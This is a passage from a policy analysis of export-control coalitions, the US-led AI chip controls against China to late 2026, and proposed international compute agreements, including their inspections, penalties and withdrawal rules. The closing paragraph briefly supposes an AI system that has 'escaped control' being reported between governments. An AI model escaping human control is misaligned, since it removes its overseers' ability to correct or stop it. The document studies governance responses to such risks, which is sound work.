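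China's absence illustrates the same difference. Joining would have lowered Chinese real income by only about 0.03 per cent in either case. If the model is roughly right, China stayed out for political reasons and would not have joined even if its economic losses had been covered. The simulations assume that no existing member would leave or weaken its measures when a new country joined, and they do not cover the much broader sanctions imposed since 2022.

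### What any coalition has to arrange

CoCom and the coalition against Russia had very different legal foundations, but both required governments to agree in detail on what to withhold. A general promise to restrict strategic goods would have left each government free to define them in its exporters' favour. Wassenaar has detailed lists too, so a list alone is not enough. Members also need some assurance that a competitor won't take the sale they have refused. CoCom provided that assurance through the consent rule, and the EU provides it through regulations that apply to firms in every member state.

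Each coalition also relied on governments to catch and punish their own firms, and the Toshiba affair suggests that someone outside a government must be able to challenge its findings about those firms. A coalition also has to deal with suppliers outside it, because Early's figures, reported in Cato Unbound, suggest that support from a single major sanctions buster makes American sanctions 30 per cent less likely to succeed in a given year.

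Compensation seems less essential. CoCom lasted for decades after large-scale American aid ended, and the coalition against Russia has never had a fund to even out its members' losses. But many members of both coalitions feared the country they were sanctioning, and partners with less at stake might have needed payment.

Informal coordination copes less well when the leading sender changes its policy. Even with weekly meetings, CoCom's members depended on the United States for technology and for pressure on outside suppliers. After 2025, European governments could continue their own sanctions because they had put them into law and controlled much of the shipping and insurance involved. If the leading sender controlled nearly all of the important technology, the other members would have far fewer means of continuing sanctions on their own.

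## What the AI chip export controls show about commitment

Since October 2022 the United States has led an effort to keep the most powerful AI chips, and the tools for making them, out of China. It controls a far larger share of this technology than it did of the world's grain in 1980. If any leading sender can hold a coalition together without costly commitments or an institution, the United States should be able to in this case.

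The AI chip supply chain runs through a few companies in five places. Nvidia and AMD design the leading AI chips in the United States. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and Samsung in South Korea also makes advanced chips. The fast memory that AI chips need comes mainly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Toolmakers in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands equip the factories. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

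Chipmaking tools have so few suppliers that the United States has only a few governments to persuade. It does need their cooperation, because if only American toolmakers left the Chinese market, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers could take over some of their customers.

The United States is using these controls to stop China from buying the chips or learning to make them. It isn't offering to lift them in return for a concession, so they aren't coercion in Drezner's sense. Partners are tempted to keep selling, as they would be under coercive sanctions, but they can't expect a settlement to end their losses.

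### From one country's rules to three

The United States began alone in October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security imposed export controls on advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking tools. It also restricted what Americans could do to help Chinese factories make advanced chips. The bureau describes these first steps in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

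Many of the chips came from factories outside the United States, so the agency also wrote two new foreign direct product rules. Such rules extend American licensing to goods made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on them, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) explains. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can need an American licence.

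In early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with the United States, but the three governments did not publish its terms. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July. In September, eleven months after the first American rules, the Dutch government began controlling ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are an older type than extreme ultraviolet machines.

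In October 2023 the United States added more chipmaking tools to its export controls, tightened its limits on chips and claimed authority over some of ASML's less advanced DUV machines. A year later the Dutch government began requiring its own export licences for those machines. A partner gains nothing by staying out if American rules stop the trade anyway, and joining at least lets it issue the licences itself.

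The December 2024 rules extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and to more foreign-made tools, including some covered only because they contain a chip made with American technology. The rules exempted equipment shipped from more than thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. As in the coalition against Russia, a government could spare its firms some American licensing requirements by running its own controls.

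### Washington changes course

American policy has both tightened and loosened since then. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and American partners and allies protested (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In April it had halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit the limits for China. It let them resume three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

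The largest change concerned the H200, a much more powerful chip. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China if the US government received a 25 per cent fee, as JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such applications, but would now judge each on its merits. The exporter must show that American customers won't face delays and that its shipments to China won't exceed half of its American sales of the same chip. An independent American laboratory must test the chips first.

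The change lifted the presumption of refusal only for chips exported to China from the United States. The presumption still applied to chips of the same power sent from other countries, wherever American rules covered those exports.

By 11 May 2026 the agency had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number Nvidia and AMD had requested, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Far fewer had arrived by July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

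The Chinese government was itself limiting imports to help domestic chipmakers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. The article also puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. The two figures are hard to reconcile because an H200 normally sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

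In November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been renting computing power in data centres abroad, which let them use chips they could not import. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the agency considers likely transit points for smuggling.

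Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China but did not explain why. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions on these older chips were needed. The January rule that allows the sales is still in force.

### The bill aimed at allied toolmakers

In April 2026, senators from both parties introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), which would have the administration negotiate with allied governments for restrictions on chipmaking equipment comparable to its own. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes the Senate version, which would allow 150 days for the talks, with a possible 90-day extension. If the talks failed, the Commerce Department would itself have to restrict the foreign equipment, including repairs and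 software updates for machines already at designated Chinese factories.

In Martin's terms, a law that requires the punishment makes the threat more credible. But the bill leaves some room to back down, because the department would have to act only if diplomacy had run its course and further delay would materially harm national security.

The bill had not passed as of early December 2026, but its sponsors expected to attach it to the annual defence bill, with a vote probably in mid-December. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the government was trying to separate the two bills because the defence bill was unlikely to fail (Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026)). On 3 December the Dutch parliament took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress to oppose the restrictions (Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026)).

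### What coordinates the controls

No organisation has ordered these controls, and Russia can block any new item in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The newest grouping is Pax Silica, an American initiative on the AI supply chain. Japan, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and Britain signed its declaration with the United States in December 2025 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025). The EU signed in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The Netherlands joined too, and 35 countries and regions took part in the second summit that month (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”*, 2026).

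Pax Silica gives its members a place to discuss export controls, but the declaration does not bind them. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, the initiative introduces no new semiconductor policies and is mainly a signal to the rest of the world. The United States set up a $250 million fund alongside it, but IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* describes the money as support for infrastructure and critical minerals, not for companies that lose Chinese customers.

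| Arrangement | Duty to restrict exports | Who checks compliance | Compensation for lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, 2023 | None made public | No joint body | None |
| Dutch and Japanese national controls | Binds firms under national law | Each government | None |
| American foreign direct product rules | Binds foreign firms under American law | US Commerce Department | None |
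| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | None | Nothing binding to check | None |

The duties in this table all fall on firms. The Dutch government could relax its controls at any time without breaking any published promise to another state. But the national controls have no renewal date, so they stay in force when allies disagree. This preserves what the partners agreed to in 2023 but does nothing to produce further measures.

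### Who loses sales

Martin's theory predicts that partners will follow a leading sender that visibly gives something up. The United States did so between 2022 and 2024, when its chip designers and toolmakers lost Chinese orders. Under the H200 policy, the government instead stood to earn money from each exception it made. If the fee applied to all of Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales, it brought in about $600 million in one quarter.

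The November rule looks more like a sacrifice, but it may involve little lost revenue. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that total revenue would not fall because other customers were already waiting for the chips. If she is right, the United States can refuse Chinese customers at almost no cost while the chip shortage lasts, and partners learn little about its resolve.

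ASML is in a different position. It expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales this year, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a complete ban on servicing machines in China would cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent, IO+ reports. ASML can sell new machines to other buyers, but it has no other customers for servicing the machines already in Chinese factories.

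American toolmakers would probably gain if the MATCH Act held their foreign rivals to the same restrictions. The Act's supporters call this fair competition, but it gives the Dutch some reason for the suspicion Mansfield described, that an industry is using the controls against its competitors.

The American regulations also limit how much the United States loses by restricting exports alone. When a foreign product that isn't covered by the controls does the same job as a restricted American tool, officials consider the American firm's application case by case. Unlike the determined sender in Martin's coercion case, the United States can therefore relax its own controls, product by product, where partners don't join.

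### What allied governments say

Sjoerdsma has cited the American chip sales in objecting to the MATCH Act. In November he told the Dutch parliament that it "doesn't add up" for the United States to impose new restrictions on its allies while very advanced American AI chips go to China. IO+ also reports that Dutch and German politicians, including the European Parliament members Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, argue that selective American enforcement could erode European trust.

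Most of the other statements are about who decides. Sjoerdsma's main objection was that the Netherlands would not let another country dictate its laws. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, opposed unilateral decisions with effects outside American territory. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Two days later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". These remarks appear in *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays Reuters and Bloomberg. The newspaper has an interest in stressing the quarrel, but Dutch sources report the same position.

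As in the Siberian pipeline dispute of 1982, the allies' statements don't show whether American inconsistency or the reach of American law mattered more to them. A consistent American policy would have removed one of the Dutch arguments, but it wouldn't have resolved the objection to American jurisdiction or prevented ASML's losses.

Dassen made a third argument for ASML in October, saying that the proposed restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has billions in Chinese sales and so has reason to say this whether or not it is true, but the American government partly agrees. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited "substantial" information that China was responding to the controls by funding its own toolmakers, and took this as a reason to tighten them. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that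 Chinese-made chips had already taken much of the market by the time the first H200s arrived. If the same happened with tools, ASML's losses would continue after the controls ended.

The Netherlands still requires licences for some DUV machines, and Sjoerdsma cited his country's strict controls as a point in its favour. Šefčovič also insisted that there was "no leakage" from Europe. On this evidence, the American reversals have helped partners argue against new measures but have not led them to abandon existing ones.

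### Compliance without agreement

The United States may not need its partners' consent to enforce its chip export controls. Two results of the November rule did not depend on a treaty, a side payment or a vote. After the rule took effect, Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for American licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The Chinese AI company Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips.

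It was also fast. The agency released the November rule on a Monday and it took effect that Thursday, while the understanding with the Netherlands and Japan took most of a year to become law. Delay gives the target time to stock up. IO+ reports that two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would hardly affect them during that time, although without ASML's maintenance their output would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months.

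Compulsion can replace some of an institution's monitoring. Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The Commerce Department has also warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. However, it exempted chips going to American-headquartered companies in the five countries with new licence requirements, provided the exporter reports them. A Malaysian-owned data centre may therefore need a licence that an American-owned one in Malaysia does not, which gives Malaysia less reason to help with enforcement.

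This approach is weak because it depends entirely on American policy, and American officials disagree about that policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that its November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers a split within the government. Three unnamed people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

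The legal basis for the November rule is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale, the agency had previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations, and it had supported a bill that would give it authority to regulate the activity. A court could strike the rule down, or a later administration could withdraw it. Firms that stopped selling because of American law would then have no reason not to resume unless their own governments had adopted similar controls.

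Governments can also organise against compulsion. Mpanzu Bamenga, a Dutch member of parliament, objected that one small American screw could give Washington a say over a whole ASML machine, and wanted the European Commission to respond because the Netherlands could not resist alone (Omroep Brabant's *Tweede Kamer wil Amerikaanse maatregelen tegen ASML van tafel krijgen*). Unlike Britain in the Falklands crisis, the Netherlands is seeking its European partners' support against the leading sender. President Macron has called for European solidarity with members under economic pressure, and the French trade minister said every EU instrument remained available, though France would not "react impulsively".

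It isn't clear that these instruments would work. EU law failed to keep most large European firms in Iran after 2018, and ASML, which depends on American parts as well as American customers, would have even more to lose by defying Washington.

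## What institutional backing an AI compute regime would need

A compute regime is an arrangement among states to restrict or monitor the chips, chipmaking tools and data centres used for advanced AI. Under existing export controls, a coalition of supplier countries keeps this technology from a target outside the group. Some researchers instead propose an agreement between the United States and China that would limit how large an AI system anyone could train. A state that violated the agreement might then be one of the two responsible for running it.

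The evidence from past sanctions fits a suppliers' coalition much better than a joint agreement. CoCom's members had to stop one another from selling to the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union had no seat on the committee. Argentina had no vote on the European embargo of 1982. Under a joint agreement, states might have to punish a member that helps make the decisions and whose trade or protection they depend on. The Security Council has never ordered sanctions on one of its permanent members. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) finds the same weakness in nuclear non-proliferation, where states with a veto can shield themselves and their allies.

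The World Trade Organization has done better at holding a leading member to its rules. In 2015 it authorised Canada and Mexico to retaliate against the United States over food labelling. The United States could not veto the decision, because such decisions stand unless every member, including the country that won, rejects them. But the United States later refused to approve new appeal judges, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear a case. A government that lost a case could then stall the ruling by appealing.

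### Who would enforce the proposed agreements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. The agreement would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, could operate only in a monitored facility. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

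An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Both would have to agree to any decision, and either could overrule the technical body that does the monitoring. That body would watch declared data centres continuously but would need the Council's approval to search a suspected secret site. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections on their own territory, while other states could not. Once both Council members agreed to an inspection, the accused state would have 24 hours to open the site.

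If the Council found a violation, it could demand the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range up to sabotage and military strikes. Any party with credible evidence could also take protective action alone as a last resort, and the Council would review it afterwards. Since the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a ruling against its own strike, so the veto would limit inspections more than military action.

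Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes giving the suppliers' coalition its own institution, an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency would set safety standards and monitor compliance. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to countries that did not comply. Belfield thinks China would probably remain outside.

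A registry would track each chip from factory to data centre, and Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start it. *OHGOOD*, a proposal on the LessWrong forum, would put an international non-profit body in charge of a similar registry. A registry can reveal that chips have gone missing, but governments would still have to respond.

Other work deals with narrower questions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how a joint agreement should end. He assumes that members can't switch off one another's chips, so their main reason to comply is their reputation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes ways to detect violations, including installing network taps, repeating part of a declared computation, and running whistleblower programmes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explicitly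 leaves enforcement aside and assumes that governments already have substantial political will.

| Proposal | Who finds a violation | Who decides on penalties | Who could block them | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The technical body, with American and Chinese intelligence | The Executive Council, or any party acting alone | The United States or China, but only within the Council | Council members fund the budget |
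| Belfield | The agency, with help from the chip registry | Supplier states, by withholding chips | Any major supplier that kept selling | Suppliers lose the sales |
| Finke | Inspectors, under a separate verification scheme | Members, through sanctions or the Security Council | A permanent member, if the case went to the Security Council | Not specified |

### What the leading state gives up

If Martin is right, partners are more likely to follow a leading sender that accepts visible losses. Under a joint agreement, the United States would take large losses from the start. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their draft the United States would give up its lead in AI, and that industry and financial markets would suffer.

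Leading powers have given up some of their own power under a treaty before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, which ended the treaty for every party in 1936.

A government may still refuse, because its technological lead also gives it influence over its partners. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. American farmers could hope to win back a lost grain market, but a country that gave up its lead in AI might never recover it.

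A suppliers' coalition would require less of the United States, which would mainly have to stop selling advanced chips to China while it asks its partners to give up sales. Ending those sales would answer only one of the Dutch objections to new controls.

### A duty that binds firms

The European Union may have restrained its members better than the UN did partly because European regulations apply directly to firms. In a compute regime, each supplier country could pass a law in advance that suspends sales as soon as inspectors report a violation. Without such a law, its government might need months to act, as the Dutch government did after the first American chip controls.

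The duty need not cover everything. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* finds strong benefits from international oversight of companies that provide computing power, but lower or mixed benefits from international rules on chip distribution. This is a reason to start with data centres, although the suppliers have most of their leverage in chip distribution.

Binding rules are dangerous if they are wrong, and an AI rule that is right today may soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a run of about 4 × 10²² operations would produce a system as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. A compute ceiling left unchanged would therefore allow much more dangerous systems.

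The draft restricts research to slow this progress. It also lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency. Such changes expire after thirty days unless the Council approves them, so either the United States or China could end them by withholding its consent.

### Inspections that a suspect cannot stop

An inspectorate needs to be able to follow up on outside information. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* notes that intelligence agencies and whistleblowers helped the IAEA detect secret nuclear work in Iraq and Iran. In the Toshiba affair, CoCom received a whistleblower's letter but had no inspectors to send.

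Scher and colleagues say they modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but their draft reverses its default. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it, and the accused state can't vote. Under the draft, an inspection goes ahead only if both the United States and China agree. The convention's rule would suit a compute regime better, but governments still might not demand inspections. None demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, possibly because they feared that others would demand the same of them.

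Governments and companies also worry that inspections would expose their secrets. Belfield writes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and that American drug companies lobbied against checks under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. A data centre may hold both military and commercial files.

The draft agreement lets the accused state approve the inspectors and limits inspections to 20 a year in each country. Belfield suggests that inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment. These limits make access more acceptable, but the accused state could use its right of approval to block inspections unless the technical body could choose the inspectors when the parties disagreed.

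Inspectors can also clear a country of a false accusation. In 2003 the United States and Britain justified invading Iraq by citing weapons that UN inspectors had not found and that turned out not to exist. The invasion went ahead, but the inspectors' reports gave other governments a reason to stay out of it.

### Which restrictions should survive disagreement

A compute regime needs rules for what happens when members disagree about its general limits on training or about the penalties for a state that breaks them.

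Finke would have the general limits last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to relax them. If the parties couldn't agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. He admits that a fixed term has drawbacks. AI developers would prepare to expand as soon as the limits expired, and lobbyists could focus their efforts on the renewal date. A member that wanted to resume training could also hold out until the agreement ended.

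Scher and colleagues gave their draft no expiry date because they think the underlying safety problems may take decades to solve. But if a limit proved mistaken, either Council member could keep it in force by refusing to change it. A country that had fallen behind might do so to hold back the leader.

The penalties could continue until inspectors confirmed that the violation had stopped, so a violator could not escape them by waiting for a renewal vote to fail. A state that complied could also count on relief, which Iraq could not. The inspectors would need a deadline, however, because a government that wanted to prolong the penalties could otherwise delay the inspection.

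### Paying the states that make the tools

The case for compensation is weaker than for the other requirements, since CoCom and the coalition against Russia lasted without much of it. But many of their members felt threatened by the target, and a government asked to stop tool exports because of a training run on another continent might not feel the same urgency.

The losses could be large, as ASML's income from servicing machines in China suggests. Under the draft joint agreement, the Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips the world produced each year. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would bear much of the resulting loss, but none of them would initially have a vote on the Council. Taiwan might not be able to sign the agreement, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement's principles, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation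 Treaty.

A compensation fund could cover losses such as ASML's servicing income and exclude sales that firms could redirect to other buyers. It would have to keep paying until the suspension ended, and it could not make up for customers a supplier permanently lost to a new competitor.

### If the leading state withdraws

The Paris Agreement on climate change survived two American withdrawals, and no other country has followed, but many members have not done what they promised. Finke also reports that by September 2025 only 57 of its 194 parties had submitted the emissions plans due that February. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, was essentially a bargain between two countries, so it ended when the United States withdrew in 2002. An agreement on AI would probably be closer to the missile treaty, because the United States and China own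 so much of the technology.

If the United States left a suppliers' coalition, Dutch and Japanese export controls would remain in force, but they could not stop Nvidia from selling chips. The remaining members could keep the registry and inspectorate running if the host government, staff and budget did not depend on Washington, but they would lose much of the intelligence and the threat of American penalties.

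The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a departing country to give twelve months' notice and to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. The other members might be able to enforce this against a small state, but they would have no safe way to make the United States comply if it refused. Scher and colleagues mention that American and Chinese officials could agree to install switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. These might discourage withdrawal, but they would also let either government do enormous damage in an unrelated dispute.

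A long notice period might also lead a government to break the agreement secretly, instead of waiting a year to leave, if it believed an outsider was about to overtake it. Finke recommends four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken. That would let members respond if an outsider acquired the chips for a very large training run and began building.

### An undeclared cluster

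Suppose American intelligence reports that a member of a compute regime is running 1,000 H100s in an undeclared data centre. At half their peak speed, the chips could reach the draft agreement's ceiling in about 23 days. The accused country also has chip factories, and a country that exports chipmaking tools must decide whether to suspend sales to those factories.

Suspending sales would cost the exporter 10. If the accusation is true and the other main suppliers also suspend sales, the pressure is worth 30 to the exporter. Otherwise it gains nothing. If p is the chance that the accusation is true and s is the chance that the others suspend, the exporter should suspend when

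30 × p × s > 10.

| Arrangement | p | s | Expected benefit | Exporter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc coalition | 60% | 50% | 9.0 | Keep selling |
| Security Council mandate | 60% | 80% | 14.4 | Suspend |
| Failed attempt to win a mandate | 60% | 40% | 7.2 | Keep selling |
| Small suppliers' body | 90% | 90% | 24.3 | Suspend |

The figures are only illustrative. In the ad hoc coalition, the United States shares its intelligence privately, so the exporter can't check it. The exporter also suspects that a competitor will keep selling. American law could change its decision. If defying Washington would reduce its payoff by 5, keeping its customers would be worth only 5, and it would suspend sales. An ad hoc coalition may be the fastest route, but it won't work if Washington wants to protect the accused country or later changes its mind.

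A Security Council mandate would bind the exporter and its competitors. The Council can act quickly when the permanent members agree, as in 2006, when it imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after the country's first nuclear test. But any permanent member could veto sanctions to protect the accused country. A permanent member could also veto sanctions against itself, because the UN Charter makes parties to a dispute abstain from votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes on sanctions. A failed vote might make the exporter more doubtful about its competitors.

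The small suppliers' body would consist of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Its inspectors would visit the site, and an adverse report would suspend sales, under laws each member had already passed, until the inspectors cleared the country. Refusing the inspectors entry could also trigger a temporary suspension. Compensation of 4 would reduce the exporter's loss from 10 to 6, so the exporter would suspend sales even if it saw only a 25 per cent chance that the other suppliers would cooperate.

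Under this arrangement, the countries that face penalties have no vote, and Belfield expects critics to object to an unfair divide like the one between nuclear and non-nuclear states. An accused country might also turn to Chinese toolmakers. A body of five can suspend sales to a smaller country, but it could hardly enforce the rules against the United States, because ASML uses American parts and TSMC depends on American customers.

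If China and the United States both belonged to the draft joint agreement and China was the accused country, it could refuse to approve an inspection. The United States would still have its own intelligence and could act alone, but the tool exporter would be no better informed than in an ad hoc coalition and might also fear retaliation. The draft would then give the United States a legal argument for force without giving other governments independent evidence.

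None of these suspensions would stop the training run in time. Chip factories can stockpile tools, and existing machines can run for many months without maintenance. Suspending tool sales can punish a violator and limit its future supply of chips, and the threat of suspension may deter others. Stopping a run that might last 23 days would require cutting the power or disabling the chips. The draft joint agreement provides for chips that the Executive Council could switch off remotely, but a secret data centre would be the hardest place to install or check them.

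### What governments had agreed by December 2026

At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, as Belfield describes. Governments also said they planned to identify levels of risk that would be severe without safeguards. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is legally binding, but covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit training or chip sales. Pax Silica places no binding duty on its members. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the two countries moving further apart on AI governance.

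The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI after President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The two governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese government called it AI. Neither statement mentions a limit on training, an inspection or a penalty.

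According to the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026), the announcement also left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, what information each side would share and when the channel would open. The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former American official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

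On 11 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had begun this work by establishing an AI dialogue. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying they also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could help them develop the technical standards inspectors would need.

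The dialogue is also part of a wider economic relationship that could break down. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the two countries extended their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November. Talks on AI might make each government more reluctant to let the truce collapse, or one might suspend the talks during a trade dispute.

Either government could use the incident channel to warn the other that an AI system in its own country had escaped control. But as the two governments have described the channel, each would depend on the other's reports of what happened there, so a government hiding a training cluster could leave it out.
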